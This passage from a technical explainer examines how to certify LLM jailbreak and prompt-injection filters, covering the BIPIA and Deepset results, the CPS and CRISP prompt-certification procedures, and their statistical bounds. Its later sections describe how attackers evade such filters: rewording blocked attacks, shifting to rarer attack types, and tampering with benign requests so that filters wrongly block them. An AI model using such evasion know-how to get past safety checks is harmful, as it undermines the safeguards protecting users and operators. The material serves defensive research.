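Even the best of these blocked one legitimate request in ten, and results varied considerably between training runs. Over 20 runs on LLaVA, KCD's R0 had a standard deviation of six percentage points. Some of JailGuard's false positives came from VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. JailGuard rotates an image and checks whether the model's answer changes, but rotating a harmless photograph can change the answer too.

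The study suggests that an operator could move the threshold to bring R0 below 1% and still detect most attacks. Its evidence is MCD's AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA, meaning that a randomly chosen attack has a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, detection at a 1% limit would be about 78%. That would still be useful, but it is well below the 97% in the table, and detection could be even lower because the tails of the real score distributions may not be normal.

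Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures for four dedicated filters in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They tested the filters on BIPIA, which contains instructions hidden in other material, and on Deepset, a small public set of direct attacks.

| Filter | R0, BIPIA | Detection, BIPIA | R0, Deepset | Detection, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
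| ProtectAI | 12% | 12% | 1% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 14% | 85% | 0% | 92% |
| Prompt Guard | 22% | 87% | 86% | 93% |
| Model Armor | 2% | 6% | 2% | 28% |

On BIPIA, ProtectAI did no better than blocking 12% of inputs at random. Model Armor's false-positive rate was low largely because it blocked so few inputs. Prompt Guard's 86% on Deepset is so far from its other result that the test set-up may have had a problem.

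A filter's false-positive rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests the test contains. Wang and colleagues use both everyday questions and OR-Bench, a collection designed to reveal excessive refusals. The contrastive-scoring study tested JailDAM, a filter that learns only from legitimate examples. When the study added unfamiliar kinds of legitimate inputs, such as questions about medical images, the share of flagged inputs that were attacks fell from 95% to 57%. That share also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test, but JailDAM's AUROC, which does not, fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

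An operator with a score and a calibration sample of legitimate requests could apply the umbrella algorithm to any of these filters. Attackers who disguised their requests could not then raise R0, as with the passive detector in the evasion game. But some attackers want the filter to refuse legitimate requests, and Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that an attacker could make Llama Guard 3, a widely studied filter, block over 97% of them.

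The calibration sample gives no protection here because the altered requests no longer follow its distribution. An attack on a few users would also barely change the average false-positive rate, as with the thirty programs that the poisoned malware detectors flagged.

### Certifying how many attacks get through

Jawad and colleagues instead limit the rate of missed attacks. They argue that a missed attack can expose the whole system, while a wrongly blocked request mainly inconveniences a user. They therefore treat attacks as class 0, so R0 is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, and detection is the share of legitimate requests that it correctly allows.

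Jawad and colleagues use a general-purpose language model as a filter that reads each request and outputs either "block" or "allow". Many such models give no usable score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and can change only the instructions, known as the system prompt. They therefore look for a prompt that allows as many legitimate requests as possible while keeping R0 at most α with high probability.

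The simpler of their two procedures, CPS, works as follows.

1. Use training data to write 20 candidate prompts, then fix the list.
2. Run each prompt on m attacks kept out of training, and count the attacks it misses.
3. From that count, calculate an upper confidence bound on the prompt's true R0.
4. Keep the prompts whose bound is at most α. If there are none, return nothing.
5. Among those that remain, choose the prompt that allows the most legitimate requests on held-out data.

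The bound in the third step is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k misses, it is the rate at which a prompt would miss k or fewer attacks with probability β. A prompt passes if

P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k) ≤ β

This is the umbrella algorithm's condition written for a fixed prompt instead of a threshold. Since any of the 20 prompts might pass by luck, the procedure divides δ, the accepted probability of a violation, equally among them. With δ = 0.1, each prompt's share β is 0.005. This Bonferroni correction holds even though all the prompts are tested on the same attacks.

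BIPIA supplied 903 attacks for certification and Deepset 149. The formula gives the largest number of misses with which a prompt can pass.

| Limit α | Misses allowed, BIPIA | Misses allowed, Deepset |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 (7.4%) | 5 (3.4%) |
| 20% | 149 (16.5%) | 17 (11.4%) |
| 30% | 235 (26.0%) | 30 (20.1%) |

With only 149 attacks, a prompt must miss fewer than 4% of them to show that its true miss rate is below 10%. Supporting a 10% limit for 20 prompts requires at least 51 attacks, even if none are missed.

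The procedure also gives a loose guarantee for legitimate requests. When certification uses 897 legitimate requests, the chosen prompt's true pass rate is, with 90% confidence, within 12 percentage points of the best among the certified prompts.

### Searching without wearing out the test data

CPS fails if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. The second procedure, CRISP, generates new prompts over up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to allow more legitimate requests and one uncertified prompt to block more attacks.

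If the search used every result on the certification attacks, it might find prompts that suit those particular attacks but miss others. CRISP therefore limits the information the search receives, using an earlier method called Guess-and-Check. It first calculates a bound from the training attacks and rejects the prompt if this bound is above α. Otherwise, it calculates a second bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, CRISP releases only that bound, so the only information the search receives from the certification attacks is that the check succeeded.

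If the check fails, CRISP releases a rounded figure and counts the failure against a limited budget. Each further check must meet a stricter confidence level, so that the total probability of a violation stays within δ. The search stops when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tried both procedures with two models as judges. These are the results for gpt-5.4-mini on separate test data.

| Data and limit | Attacks missed, CPS | Legitimate requests blocked, CPS | Attacks missed, CRISP | Legitimate requests blocked, CRISP |
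|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, 10% | no prompt | no prompt | 1% | 22% |
| BIPIA, 20% | no prompt | no prompt | 14% | 15% |
| BIPIA, 30% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| Deepset, 10% | no prompt | no prompt | 4% | 6% |
| Deepset, 20% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Deepset, 30% | 15% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. A basic, unoptimised prompt with the same judge missed 38% of the attacks in BIPIA and 35% in Deepset. Across both judges, CPS found no acceptable prompt in four of twelve settings, while CRISP found one in all twelve.

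CRISP was not always the better choice. With the older gpt-4o-mini as the judge and a 10% limit on BIPIA, its prompt missed 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of legitimate requests, while the CPS prompt missed 6% and blocked 16%. CRISP's training bound is computed from about a third as many attacks as the certification bound, which may be why it sometimes selects very cautious prompts.

Jawad and colleagues also applied the procedures to filters that check a model's answers for leaks of its confidential instructions or for private information. With a 30% limit on missed violations, the certified prompts missed between 8% and 22%. The filters for leaked instructions blocked the largest share of acceptable answers, reaching 40% with CRISP.

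To check the guarantee, they redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each draw. With the miss rate limited to 20%, CRISP returned a prompt in 49 runs, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data. With a 30% limit, all 50 runs returned a prompt that stayed within it. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method is cautious. The 50 draws came from the same pool of about 1,500 attacks, so they don't test whether the guarantee holds for attacks from other sources.

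### When the attacker writes the protected class

The certificate assumes that the attacks used for certification and later attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter. Attackers normally adapt, so this assumption is much harder to defend for attacks than for legitimate requests.

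Suppose a filter misses 2% of a familiar kind of attack and half of a rarer kind, and the sampled attacks are 90% familiar and 10% rarer. R0 is then 6.8%, and a prompt with that rate on BIPIA's 903 attacks would pass at a 10% limit. If later attackers use the two kinds equally, R0 rises to 26%. If they all switch to the rarer kind, it rises to 50%. This can happen without any new kind of attack, and more certification data from the original mix would not prevent it.

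Safety filters can fail on new kinds of attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that, when their training data contained no such attacks, both KCD and MCD failed on conversations that became harmful over several turns. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection. Developers can therefore adapt a filter quickly, but only after someone has noticed the new attack.

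An attacker can also reword a blocked attack and try again. Jawad and colleagues tested up to 100 variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, counting an attack as successful if the filter allowed any variant. Filter prompts from two ordinary optimisers let through 80% of the attacks, while the CRISP prompt certified at 10% let through no more than 7%. If each variant had an independent 2% chance of passing, 87% of the attacks would have succeeded, so the CRISP prompt must block most attacks consistently, however they are worded.

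That is encouraging, but 7% of 30 attacks is two, and with such a small sample the true rate could be almost 20%. The attacker also chose from a prepared list of variants instead of learning from each refusal. Jawad and colleagues treat the result as a robustness check that the certificate doesn't cover.

The choice of class 0 matters a lot in the running example. Suppose the false-positive rate is limited to 5% and the attacker can move the scores of one class by 1 towards the other.

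| What the attacker does | Class 0 is legitimate requests | Class 0 is attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises attacks | Blocked legitimate requests stay at 5%; detected attacks fall from 64% to 26% | Missed attacks rise from 5% to 26%; allowed legitimate requests stay at 64% |
| Tampers with legitimate requests | Blocked legitimate requests rise from 5% to 26%; detected attacks stay at 64% | Missed attacks stay at 5%; allowed legitimate requests fall from 64% to 26% |

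Attackers write their own messages, so they can usually disguise an attack much more easily than they can tamper with other people's requests. A limit on blocked legitimate requests is therefore more likely to hold than a limit on missed attacks. But it may not be the limit the operator needs, because a filter can meet it easily while letting almost every attack through, as Model Armor's results on BIPIA illustrate.

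An operator who wants to guard against missed attacks could instead set a worst-case limit on them, as with bounded perturbations, but this requires a bound on the attacker's changes. Such a bound is hard to define for text because a person can express the same harmful request in many ways that share few words.

The remaining option is to test the filter again whenever a new kind of attack appears. For a single fixed prompt with α = δ = 0.1, the binomial formula requires at least 22 independent examples of the new attack if the prompt misses none of them, and at least 38 if it misses one. The new certificate covers only attacks like those in the sample, and attackers can switch to a different kind as soon as they notice that the old ones no longer work.
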